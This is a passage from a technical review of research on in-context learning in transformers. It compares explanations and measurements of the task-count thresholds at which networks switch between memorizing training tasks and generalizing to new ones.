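To find out which part of the network sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues used their small network that contains only the task-vector circuit. They varied the width of its task vector and the depth of both the encoder, which reads the pairs of symbols, and the decoder, which makes the prediction. As a proxy for the second threshold, they used the number of chains at which this network's training loss stopped being lower than that of the pair-counting rule.

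| Change | Effect on the number of chains |
|---|---|
| Second hidden layer in the encoder | Almost none |
| Wider task vector, up to about 100 numbers | Roughly exponential increase |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Increase from about 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 |

The encoder matters little because telling chains apart is fairly easy. The decoder has to produce the right probabilities for every combination of chain and current symbol, which is much harder. The memory limit therefore depends on more than the total number of weights, and two networks of the same size could have different limits if one has a narrower task vector or a shallower decoder.

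These experiments are better evidence of which parts matter than of where the full transformer's threshold lies. In the small network, a decoder with one hidden layer, the same depth as the transformer's last feedforward layer, reached its limit at about 100 chains, far below the 7,000 estimated for the transformer. The runs were also limited to 400,000 steps, so a network that failed to beat the counting rule might have been unable to memorize enough, or might have needed more training.

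### How far the two explanations fit together

Gibson and colleagues argue that the two thresholds reconcile the competing explanations. The race determines whether the general solution appears, and the limit on memory determines whether it lasts:

| Number of chains | What forms first | Lowest training loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizing | Memorizing | The network memorizes |
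| About 94 to 7,000 | General solution | Memorizing | The network generalizes, then returns to memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | General solution | General solution | The network keeps generalizing |

If there are two thresholds, studies could disagree about the cause because they measured different ones. Nguyen and Reddy measured the point at which copying forms, which corresponds to the first threshold, and they say their theory doesn't rule out capacity limits in other settings. The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues is more like the second, because it separates networks that move back towards memorizing with more data from those that don't. The race account's success with copied labels is therefore weak evidence about what sets the regression threshold. Testing whether a race sets that threshold too would require changing the learning speeds in a regression network, as Gibson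 and colleagues did for Markov chains.

The evidence is stronger for the first threshold than for the second. Researchers changed the learning speeds and saw the first threshold move. The evidence for the second is a fitted curve and a smaller network in which a similar limit depends on width and depth. The other estimate, of about 5,000 chains, is reasonably close, but it is also an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that a network would never memorize.

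A very long delay before a network returns to memorizing could also look like a limit on memory. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the threshold by a preference for simpler solutions, which delays that return disproportionately when there are many tasks. They found that networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more, and attribute this to a weaker preference for simplicity, but a larger memory or faster memorizing could also explain it.

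Image generators show a similar pattern with training images instead of tasks. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* reports that larger training sets delayed memorization, even when networks were compared after seeing each image the same number of times. Longer training also raised the number of images needed to prevent memorization. The paper predicts that this number will level off at a limit set by the network's size, but this limit, too, is an extrapolation.

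The image generators had up to 16 million weights. The race account is based on much smaller networks, with one attention layer for the labels and two for the Markov chains. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger models may contain many interacting circuits, and that natural tasks often have no clear line between memorizing and generalizing. In such models, it may be hard to identify two competing solutions whose learning speeds could be measured or changed.

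## Can a trade-off between fit and complexity predict the switch?

Both explanations so far depend on how much the network can store or how fast its parts learn. Wurgaft and colleagues instead ask which solution a rational learner would use, given how well each one fits the training data and how complicated it is. They turn the answer into a formula for the network's outputs. Their answer also bears on an older dispute about whether networks that generalize are Bayesian.

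### Are networks above the threshold "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues used the word "non-Bayesian" in the title of their 2023 study because they treated the list of training tasks as the correct prior. Under that prior, a network that matches ridge regression instead of the memorizing predictor is not Bayesian.

But ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a prior that covers all possible tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore think it more useful to ask under which assumptions a network is Bayesian. They propose two levels of inference. Within a sequence, each ideal predictor assigns probabilities to the possible tasks. Over the course of training, the learner also assigns probabilities to the two predictors. The simpler predictor has a higher prior probability, and the one that fits better gains probability as data accumulates. Such a learner can rationally use ridge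 regression for a long time, until the memorizing predictor's better fit outweighs its greater complexity.

Almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so this claim has little content unless the prior is specified in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues fix the prior's form and leave one constant adjustable, which makes the claim testable.

### Deriving the formula

Let $D$ be the task count and $N$ the number of training steps. The predicted output is a mixture of the two ideal predictors,

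$$h = \rho\, P_{\text{mem}} + (1 - \rho)\, P_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the memorizing predictor and $\eta$ is the logarithm of its odds against the generalizing one. By Bayes' rule, $\eta$ is the sum of two parts, one from the training data and one from the prior.

The data's contribution to the log odds depends on how well each predictor fits. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be the average training loss of the generalizing predictor minus that of the memorizing predictor. This difference is positive and shrinks as the number of tasks $D$ grows. An ideal learner would add $\Delta L(D)$ to the log odds in favor of memorizing for every sample. Networks use their data less efficiently. Their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with the excess after $N$ steps proportional to $1/N^\alpha$. The sum of this excess over $N$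 steps grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues use this sum as the effective amount of data, so the evidence for memorizing becomes $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} \Delta L(D)$, where the constant $\gamma$ sets the scale.

For the prior, they borrow an idea from algorithmic information theory. The complexity $K$ of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, every extra bit would halve the probability. A smaller $\beta$ makes the penalty milder. The log odds are then

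$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(D)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\big).$$

No algorithm can compute $K$ exactly, so they estimate an upper limit by compression. For each predictor, they take the Python code and any stored numbers it needs, compress the bundle with four standard programs and keep the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's bundle contains the whole list of tasks, so it grows with $D$, while the generalizing predictor's stays the same size.

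The losses and complexities therefore come from the ideal predictors alone. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network's outputs.

### One network, two thresholds

As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The generalizing predictor takes 4,000 bits, and the memorizing predictor takes 200 more for each stored task. The loss gap $\Delta L$ is 0.04 with 64 tasks and 0.02 with 256.

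With 64 tasks, the memorizing predictor takes 16,800 bits, and the complexity penalty is $0.693 \times (7.00 - 5.25) \approx 1.21$. With 256 tasks, it takes 55,200 bits, and the penalty is about 2.51. After 10,000 steps, the evidence for memorizing with 64 tasks is $0.3 \times 100 \times 0.04 = 1.2$, almost equal to the penalty, so the two predictors are about equally favored. With 256 tasks, the evidence is 0.6, well below the penalty, so the generalizing predictor is still strongly favored.

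| Training steps | Weight of memorizing, 64 tasks | Weight of memorizing, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 97% |

The same network thus has a threshold of 64 tasks after about 10,000 steps and of 256 tasks after about 175,000. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time $N^*$ at which memorizing takes over:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}(D)^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

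Here, four times as many tasks make the delay about 17 times as long. The penalty roughly doubles and the loss gap halves, so the fraction becomes about 4.2 times as large, and the delay grows with the square of that fraction. If the loss gap became extremely small, the delay could exceed any practical training run.

### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in their urn, regression and classification settings, with task counts from 4 to 4,096. They fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of task count and training time and kept the rest for checking. Averaged over 72 maps of task count against training time, covering different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions, the results were:

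| Setting | Match with the network's outputs | Correlation of $\rho$ with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Regression | 0.97 (share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column is more impressive. On seen tasks, the two ideal predictors often give similar answers, so even a wrong mixture of them could match the outputs fairly well. The formula also reproduced the relative distance, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

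The formula also needs only three fitted numbers. Park, Lubana and colleagues had described their Markov-chain networks as mixtures too, but they fitted the weights separately at each task count and training time, which would take more than 900 fitted numbers for many of the maps here. Leaving out any of the formula's three numbers made its predictions worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, it predicted that memorizing would take over much too early.

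However, it applies only after an initial period of training, since an untrained network resembles neither predictor. The researchers also fitted and tested it on sequences from tasks the network had seen in training. They describe testing it on new tasks, which would be a harder test, as an important next step.

### Does memorizing always return?

The formula predicts that the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than the task count. To test this in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for much longer, up to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time did grow faster than the task count, but the last two networks to switch did so later than predicted. The researchers attribute this to how they lowered the learning rate during training.

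With a constant learning rate, the networks also tended to stop partway towards the memorizing predictor, while the formula predicts that they will reach it. Lowering the learning rate sometimes fixed this, but the result was sensitive to the training setup. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000 (the learning rate rises during warm-up).

If the formula holds however long training lasts, no threshold is fixed, because each one rises with training time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their own regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept shifting towards memorizing throughout 100,000 training steps.

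The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because the networks were approaching both predictors at once. Suppose the two predictors are 0.45 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The network is now closer to ridge regression, but its relative distance has risen from 0.06 to 0.14, which counts as a move towards memorizing. Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance, and by that measure these networks behaved as their paper had described. Wurgaft and colleagues think the networks would probably turn away from ridge regression eventually, but this is an extrapolation. Their regression problem also had much less noise than the original (a variance of 0.03 instead of 0.25), so the thresholds need not match.

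### Complexity measured in the weights

The length of a Python program may be a poor measure of how simple an algorithm is for a transformer. Carroll and colleagues instead measure complexity from the network's weights. They study regression networks that first behave like ridge regression and later specialize in their training tasks. They explain this change with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs.

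In this theory, a solution is a region of weight settings around a point with low loss. The Bayesian posterior probability of a region depends on its loss and on how much room it offers, meaning how many nearby settings work about as well. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures this room and acts as an effective number of parameters. In a textbook model where every parameter matters, it equals half their number. If one can change many weights without harming the predictions, it is smaller. After $n$ samples, the log odds between the two regions are approximately

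$$\log \frac{p_n(\text{mem})}{p_n(\text{ridge})} \approx n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}} - \ell_{\text{mem}}) - (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}}) \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can lead at first and a more accurate one later. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, for instance, memorizing takes over after about 55,000 samples. If the loss gap halves and the complexity gap doubles, it takes about 250,000.

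The formula suggests three kinds of training path. With few tasks, memorizing should be both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so the network should memorize from the start. With an intermediate number, memorizing is more accurate but more complex, so the network should learn ridge regression before it memorizes. With many tasks, memorizing is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should learn ridge regression and keep using it until training ends.

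To see whether real networks follow these paths, Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's outputs throughout its training, using 512 sequences from one task that every training list shared. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these outputs varied most. The second direction closely followed the difference between memorizing and ridge regression, although the analysis had not used either predictor. The paths of networks trained on intermediate numbers of tasks bent along this direction towards ridge regression before turning to memorizing, and the bend grew with the number of tasks. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation in the outputs.

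They estimated $\lambda$ by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As the explanation requires, the estimate for networks that memorized increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where networks began to visit ridge regression first.

Above 32 tasks, however, the complexity estimate stopped rising, even though the memorizing predictor has more to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks no longer fully matched that predictor. So far, the evidence for a growing complexity penalty covers only lists of up to 32 tasks, and the longer delays above that might come mostly from the shrinking loss gap. Also, the theory describes Bayesian inference over weights, while these networks learned by gradient descent, so Carroll and colleagues use it only for qualitative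 predictions.

### How much data each solution needs

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, October 2026) presents a theory that needs no fitted constants. It describes the urn setting as documents about different topics. Each of the $D$ tasks is a topic that assigns a probability to each of $V$ symbols. Each of the $n$ training documents contains $T$ symbols drawn from one topic.

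Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics. When a learner estimates a set of free numbers from data, its average excess loss per symbol is about half the count of those numbers, divided by the number of training symbols. The memorizing predictor needs $D(V-1)$ probabilities, so the excess is about

$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2nT}.$$

Memorizing therefore requires many more than $DV$ training symbols. This limit comes from an ideal Bayesian learner, which no other learner can outperform on average over random sets of topics.

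The generalizing predictor is a counting rule, as for Markov chains, but it counts single symbols. A network that has to learn this rule from data must find out how the counts determine the prediction, which takes about $V^2$ numbers. The rule becomes useful once the resulting excess, $V^2/(2nT)$, is smaller than the gain $g$ that the rule offers over guessing. This happens at

$$n_{\text{gen}} \approx \frac{V^2}{2Tg}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad n_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{DV}{T}$$

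for memorizing. The general solution comes first if $D$ is much larger than $V/(2g)$. More topics delay memorizing in direct proportion but do not affect when the general solution appears.

With 32 distinct symbols and documents of 128 symbols, the gain is about 0.23 per symbol, which puts the task-count threshold on the order of 70 topics. With 512 topics, the general solution should become useful at about 2,200 training symbols, and the scale for memorizing is about 16,400. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates of when the switch happens. Full memorizing must come much later than 16,400 symbols, because that many symbols fill only 128 documents, too few to cover 512 topics.

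Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on fixed collections of documents and stopped each run when its loss on fresh documents from the training topics was lowest. When they plotted this loss against $nT/(DV)$, the curves for different numbers of topics and symbols nearly coincided and declined at the predicted rate. The loss on new topics first fell at a point that did not depend on the number of topics, then rose again once the number of training symbols passed about $DV$. They conclude that general solutions must eventually fade as the data grows, unless something limits the network or its training.

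This theory affects how to interpret the term "non-Bayesian". The memorizing predictor is optimal only for a learner that already knows the training tasks. A Bayesian learner that knows how topics are distributed, but hasn't seen any documents, would start with the counting rule and move towards memorizing as it learned the topics. It would do this without a separate preference for simplicity.

But scarce data cannot explain the original regression result. If the same way of counting applies there, 32,768 tasks have about 262,000 coefficients, and the networks of Raventós and colleagues were trained on about two billion examples, or nearly 8,000 per coefficient. An ideal learner would have known the tasks well after that much data, so something about the networks or their training must have kept them close to ridge regression.

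The urn experiments may show the same inefficiency. In the topic theory, the data needed to memorize grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the delay Wurgaft and colleagues measured grew faster than that. But Cagnetta and Christensen count distinct documents and choose the best network and training length for each collection, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues follow one network over time as it receives fresh sequences. The extra delay could therefore arise because a network of fixed size learns less and less from each new sequence. A theory of training on topic data could test this, but Cagnetta and Christensen leave that for later work.

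### Does the formula explain the switch or only fit it?

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does more than summarize data, because it predicted the growing delay and could have been wrong. But it assumes the bias towards simple solutions instead of deriving it, and some of its success comes from adjusting the constants. For example, the fitted $\beta$ fell as the feedforward layers got wider. The formula can account for this change only by fitting $\beta$ to the results, so it can't predict $\beta$ for an untested width.

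The measure of complexity also failed in one group of experiments. In three classification setups with 16-dimensional items, the networks memorized short lists even though this gave them almost no advantage in loss. Memorizing a few items must therefore have been much simpler for them than copying a label from the context, but the compressed programs for the two strategies were about equally long. The researchers multiplied the length of the generalizing program by five in these setups, which mostly restored the match. An independent measure of what is simple for a transformer would make such corrections unnecessary.

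### Is it a rival to the race?

The trade-off and the race between the two solutions will often lead to the same prediction, since a simple solution is usually also quick to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues present their work as a higher-level description, leaving open how training produces the trade-off. They note that general solutions also fade in the urn setting, where the one-layer network never forms an induction head, so an explanation based on induction heads cannot cover every case.

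The two accounts make different predictions when an experiment changes only the speed of learning. Gibson and colleagues slowed one step of the induction head in their Markov-chain networks, and the number of chains needed for the head to form roughly doubled. The change affected neither the loss nor the program length of either ideal predictor, so the formula would not have predicted the shift, though its constants could be refitted afterwards.

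The trade-off has more difficulty explaining Nguyen and Reddy's label-copying task. Copying and memorizing can both answer every training question, so their losses are nearly equal. The formula therefore favours the shorter program, which is copying for all but the shortest lists of pairs. Yet networks trained on far fewer than 10,000 pairs memorized them and never learned to copy. The classification task of Wurgaft and colleagues avoids nearly equal losses by adding noise to the items, which makes copying less reliable and gives memorizing a lower loss.

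The evidence therefore favors the race account as an explanation of which solution forms first. The trade-off is more useful once the general solution has formed, because it links the loss gap and the number of tasks to the time before the network goes back to memorizing. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory connects the two approaches by describing a race measured in data instead of training steps, in which the solution with fewer numbers to estimate has a head start.

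## How does the threshold change with task dimension and model size?

The measured task-count threshold rises roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients in the regression task. It would rise exponentially if a network could generalize only after seeing a training task close to every new one, because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

### About 2,000 tasks per coefficient

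Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients. They gave each sequence twice as many examples as coefficients and set the noise variance to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 respectively, so that noise stayed the same share of the output. All three measurements used a 12-layer transformer with 256 numbers per position, because matching ridge regression on the hardest version required a large enough network. The threshold was again the task count above which more data from the same tasks brings the network closer to ridge regression.

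The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient. Three points are too few to determine the exact relation. If each threshold is known only to within a factor of two, the rise from 8 to 32 coefficients could be anything from twofold to eightfold. The threshold would then grow as the number of coefficients to a power between 0.5 and 1.5, which is far from exponential even at the upper end.

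By a rough calculation, the training tasks cover little of the task space at the threshold. With 8 coefficients and $2^{14}$ tasks, the nearest training vector to a typical new one is about 1.0 away, or a little over a third of the typical vector length of 2.8. With 32 coefficients and $2^{16}$ tasks, the nearest one is about 4.5 away, or roughly four fifths of the typical length of 5.7. Reducing that fraction to its value with 8 coefficients would take on the order of $10^{15}$ training tasks, but the trained network needed only four times as many tasks with 32 coefficients as with 8.

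Raventós and colleagues found the same contrast when they fixed the list at $2^{20}$ tasks, which is above the threshold in every version. As the number of coefficients grew, the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression on new tasks, while the trained network stayed about equally close to it.

It is less clear why the threshold rises at all. One possible reason is that memorizing saves more examples when there are more coefficients. At this noise level, one example provides at most about 2.5 bits. Picking one task from a list of $2^{14}$ takes 14 bits, or about six examples, and picking one from $2^{16}$ takes about seven. Ridge regression needs roughly as many examples as there are coefficients, so its disadvantage on seen tasks is small with 8 coefficients and large with 32. That could raise the threshold, but it also makes it more surprising that the increase is so modest.

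By contrast, Goddard and colleagues found that the required spread of tasks was the same in three and ten dimensions, a cap of about 120°.

### Weight decay and network size

In their 8-layer network, Raventós and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights across three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. Above the threshold, however, networks trained with a stronger penalty were less accurate, ending up further from ridge regression. A low threshold therefore doesn't imply good predictions on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training may have a built-in bias that acts like a penalty and helps cause the switch to a general algorithm when there is no explicit penalty.

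Widening or deepening the 4-layer network raised its threshold, but widening the 8-layer network did not affect the threshold, perhaps because memory limits only the smaller network.

Counting weights gives some support to this idea. By a standard estimate, the 4-layer network has about 0.2 million weights in its layers and the 8-layer network has about 1.6 million, eight times as many. The 8-layer network's threshold is also about eight times as high, so at its threshold each network has between eight and nine weights for every coefficient on the list. The 12-layer network has about 9.4 million weights, but with 8 coefficients its threshold is no higher than that of the 8-layer network.

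The results for different numbers of coefficients also suggest that a fixed memory limit does not set the threshold in the 12-layer network. If the network could store only a fixed number of coefficients, it could memorize fewer vectors as they got longer, and the threshold would fall. Instead, the threshold rose fourfold when the vectors became four times as long, so the total number of coefficients at the threshold grew from about 130,000 to 2.1 million. Memory might begin to matter at 2.1 million, where the network has only 4.5 weights per coefficient.

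### An exact theory with one task per coefficient

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* derives a much lower threshold for a simplified network. Ordinary attention turns its comparisons into weights with an exponential function called the softmax. Linear attention uses the raw comparisons, and the network in the theory also has no feedforward layers. Apart from one minor term, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

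$$\hat y = x^\top \Gamma \left(\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients, $\ell$ is the number of examples, and $\Gamma$ is a matrix with $d^2$ entries. The inputs are scaled to have a length of about 1. The expression in brackets is then a noisy estimate of the task vector, and training chooses the $\Gamma$ that best corrects it.

The theory describes what happens when the problem becomes infinitely large. The number of coefficients, the context length $\ell$, the number of tasks $k$ and the number of training sequences $n$ all go to infinity together, with the ratios

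$$\alpha = \frac{\ell}{d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n}{d^2}$$

held fixed. The number of sequences has to grow as $d^2$ because $\Gamma$ has about that many entries to learn. In this limit the random details of the data average out, and the errors on seen and new tasks follow exact formulas. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with 100 to 140 coefficients agree with it.

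The formulas become simple if one then lets the context and the training data grow without bound. For outputs without noise, the error on new tasks minus the error on seen tasks is

$$g = \begin{cases} 1 - \kappa & \text{if } \kappa < 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1. \end{cases}$$

Noise multiplies the first line by a constant and leaves the second unchanged. The transition therefore comes at one task per coefficient.

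This result has a geometric interpretation. With 100 coefficients and 60 training tasks, the task vectors span only 60 of the 100 directions. Training never requires the other 40, so the network does not learn to use them and misses the part of a new task that lies along them. This leaves a gap of 0.4, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With at least 100 tasks, the task vectors span all 100 directions.

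With a finite context, the change is smoother, and the gap shrinks as $1/\kappa$ for large $\kappa$. The memorizing predictor's gap shrinks far more slowly, because closing it requires a number of tasks exponential in $d$.

### Why trained transformers need so many more

The theory requires one task per coefficient, while the transformers of Raventós and colleagues needed about 2,000, probably mainly because the simplified network cannot memorize the way a full transformer can. The memorizing predictor weights each stored vector by an exponential function of its error, which a single matrix applied to an average cannot reproduce. $\Gamma$ also has the same number of entries however many vectors there are to store. The simplified network can learn which directions the training tasks use, but little else about them. A full transformer can also learn the individual vectors, and doing so can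 lower its training error even when there are far more tasks than needed to cover every direction. With 64 tasks and 8 coefficients, or eight tasks per coefficient, the 8-layer transformer still behaved almost exactly like the memorizing predictor.

But another experiment in the linear-attention paper shows that softmax attention alone does not raise the threshold. It used a transformer with two blocks, each with softmax attention and a feedforward layer, on tasks with 20, 40 and 80 coefficients. The gap in performance between new and seen tasks approached zero at slightly less than one training task per coefficient.

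This transformer was trained many times over on a fixed set of $10d^2$ sequences (16,000 for 40 coefficients), whereas the 8-layer network of Raventós and colleagues received 128 million fresh ones. It was also much narrower, with about as many numbers per position as there were coefficients, and it predicted only the last output of each sequence. Any of these differences could have kept it from learning the individual tasks, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

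How the threshold is measured may also explain part of the difference. Judged by their final behaviour, the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues resembled ridge regression with 362 or more training tasks, or about 45 per coefficient, although their setup differed in other ways too. Forty-five is far fewer than 2,000 but still far more than one, so the way of measuring is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

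The two numbers probably mark different thresholds. At roughly one task per coefficient, the training tasks contain enough information to show what the whole family looks like. At the higher number, training stops moving the network towards memorizing the individual tasks, even if it could memorize them.

### How many tasks are enough

A related theory asks how many tasks are sufficient without testing for memorization. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a linear-attention model of the same form. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent on $T$ tasks, using one sequence from each and never repeating any. They proved that the model's error exceeds the best possible error for such a model by at most about

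$$\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{\log T},$$

up to constants and a second term that shrinks quickly with training. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many of the $d^2$ entries the data actually force the model to learn. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it is $d^2$. If they vary in only $s$ directions, it is at most about $s^2$, however many coefficients there are.

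Wu and colleagues also show that the best model of this form performs nearly as well as ridge regression when the context at test time is about as long as in training. They consider their theory consistent with the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but it cannot explain the threshold, because no task appears twice in their setup and so remembering one brings no benefit.

From 8 to 32 coefficients, the measured threshold rose only fourfold, while the bound, which scales as $d^2$, seems to predict a 16-fold rise. The mismatch arises because each task supplies exactly one sequence, so $T$ counts both tasks and sequences. In the asymptotic theory, which separates the two, the number of sequences must grow as $d^2$ but the number of tasks only as $d$. The experiments fit the linear relation for tasks, though with about 2,000 tasks per coefficient instead of one.

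Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, also give each of their $P$ training sequences its own task, but they train on the same sequences repeatedly and solve for the whole course of training. Their linear-attention model has a quadratic loss, so its weights can be split into independent combinations $z_i$. Each combination follows

$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t} z_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i},$$

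where $b_i$ and $\Lambda_i$ depend only on the training data and the penalty on large weights. A large $\Lambda_i$ means that the combination quickly reaches its final value, and a small one means that it barely moves for a long time.

With $d = 10$ coefficients, the model has 110 weights that matter. When Bai and Huang trained it on 10 sequences, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. In a version with about $d^2$ weights and no penalty, training on fewer than $d^2$ sequences leaves some combinations with $\Lambda_i = 0$, so the data don't constrain them. That version started to generalize somewhere above $P = d^2 = 100$ sequences.

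Memorizing here means fitting particular sequences, including their examples and queries, which is a narrower meaning than in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. A model that memorizes in this sense would not necessarily do well on fresh examples from the same tasks. The result therefore describes ordinary overfitting and should be grouped with the $d^2$ sequences of the other two theories. Bai and Huang also note that their transition is not strictly a phase transition, because they study finite networks and datasets.

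### A richer network can need more tasks

The theories so far cover linear tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), Gu, Xu and Zdeborová extend the analysis to tasks of the form

$$y = f\!\left(\frac{a^\top x}{\sqrt d}\right) + \text{noise}.$$

Each task is one direction $a$, and all tasks share the same nonlinear function $f$. In the experiments, $f$ is the sum of a linear and a quadratic part, and there are 32 inputs.

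They compare two learners. The first, which they call a feature learner, applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then learns a curve that converts the result into a prediction. Its attention matrix has $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries. The second, a kernel learner, first expands the inputs into 559 fixed features, which are the inputs themselves and combinations of their squares and products. Its attention matrix has about 312,000 entries.

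Gu and colleagues trained the kernel learner and the feature learner on 1.2 million sequences from only 24 tasks. The kernel learner had a slightly lower error on seen tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354). Always answering zero gives an error of 1. With more training tasks, the kernel learner lost its advantage on seen tasks. Their formulas rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but agree closely with these experiments.

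The number of directions that each attention layer works with helps explain the result. With 24 tasks, the feature learner has 0.75 tasks per direction, while the kernel learner has only 0.04 because it must learn the structure of a 559-dimensional space from the same tasks. A network with a richer internal representation can thus need more tasks even when the tasks are unchanged. The kernel learner can also need longer contexts, since learning the quadratic part takes on the order of $d^2$ examples, while the feature learner needs on the order of $d$.

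This is only suggestive evidence about ordinary transformers, because the kernel learner's features are fixed in advance, whereas a wider transformer can learn to ignore irrelevant features.

### Do larger networks need more tasks or fewer?

Kirsch and colleagues found that larger transformers generalized more readily on scrambled image datasets, while Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised its threshold. These findings are compatible if model size has more than one effect.

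A network must first be large enough to carry out the general solution. A small transformer may be unable to classify images from raw pixels by comparing them with up to 99 labelled examples, however many tasks it sees. In experiments on this problem, larger transformers also had more accessible memory, which predicted performance better than the number of weights did. Extra size could therefore make generalizing possible in this setting.

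Ridge regression with 8 coefficients is a much easier procedure. The 4-layer transformer could already come near it, so extra layers and width could help store tasks instead. The same researchers needed a larger network for 32 coefficients, which suggests that a very small one would have been unable to do the regression. Markov chains give a clearer example, since one-layer transformers never learned to count pairs, however many chains they were trained on.

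The studies also measured different things. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether a network of a given size worked on new tasks, while Raventós and colleagues tested how it responded to more data. The 4-layer regression network had a lower threshold than the 8-layer network, but its predictions were less accurate overall. A larger network can need more tasks to cross the threshold but predict better afterward.

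The results suggest that making a network larger first makes the general solution possible, then raises the number of tasks needed, and eventually has little further effect. No study has followed one type of task through all three stages. Training networks of several sizes on regression with 32 coefficients would test this directly.

The effect of model size also depends on which part of the network grows. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward layers increased memorization, while Singh and colleagues found that wider internal vectors strengthened in-context learning.

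### Comparing thresholds across studies

The table lists the main thresholds with the conditions under which researchers measured them. Width is the number of values that represent each position.

| Study | Task and its size | Network | Training | What marks the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression vector, 8 coefficients | 4 layers, width 64 | 500,000 to 2 million steps | More data brings the network closer to ridge regression | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
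| Raventós and colleagues | Regression vector, 8 coefficients | 8 layers, width 128 | 500,000 to 1 million steps | As above | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression vector, 8, 16 or 32 coefficients | 12 layers, width 256 | 500,000 steps | As above | About $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ or $2^{16}$ |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression vector, 8 coefficients | 2 layers, width 512 | 150,000 steps | Final predictions resemble ridge regression | 362 |
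| *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* | Regression vector, $d$ coefficients | Linear attention | Best fit to a fixed dataset | No gap between new and seen tasks | $d$ |
| *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* | Regression vector, 20, 40 or 80 coefficients | 2 blocks with softmax attention | Typically 10,000 passes through a fixed dataset | Gap close to zero | Slightly below $d$ |
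| Bai and Huang | Regression vector with one sequence, 10 coefficients | Linear attention | Until the error settles | Error on new tasks falls during training | Between 10 and 100 |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled image dataset, 784 pixels | Transformers of several sizes | Varied | Works on new tasks | About $2^{13}$, higher in some runs |
| Park, Lubana and colleagues | Markov chain, 10 states | 2 layers | 839 steps | Low error on new chains | 64 |
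| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chain, 10 states | 2 layers, width 64 | Any point in training | An induction head forms | About 94 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chain, 10 states | 2 layers, width 64 | Extrapolated | The network never memorizes | About 7,000 |
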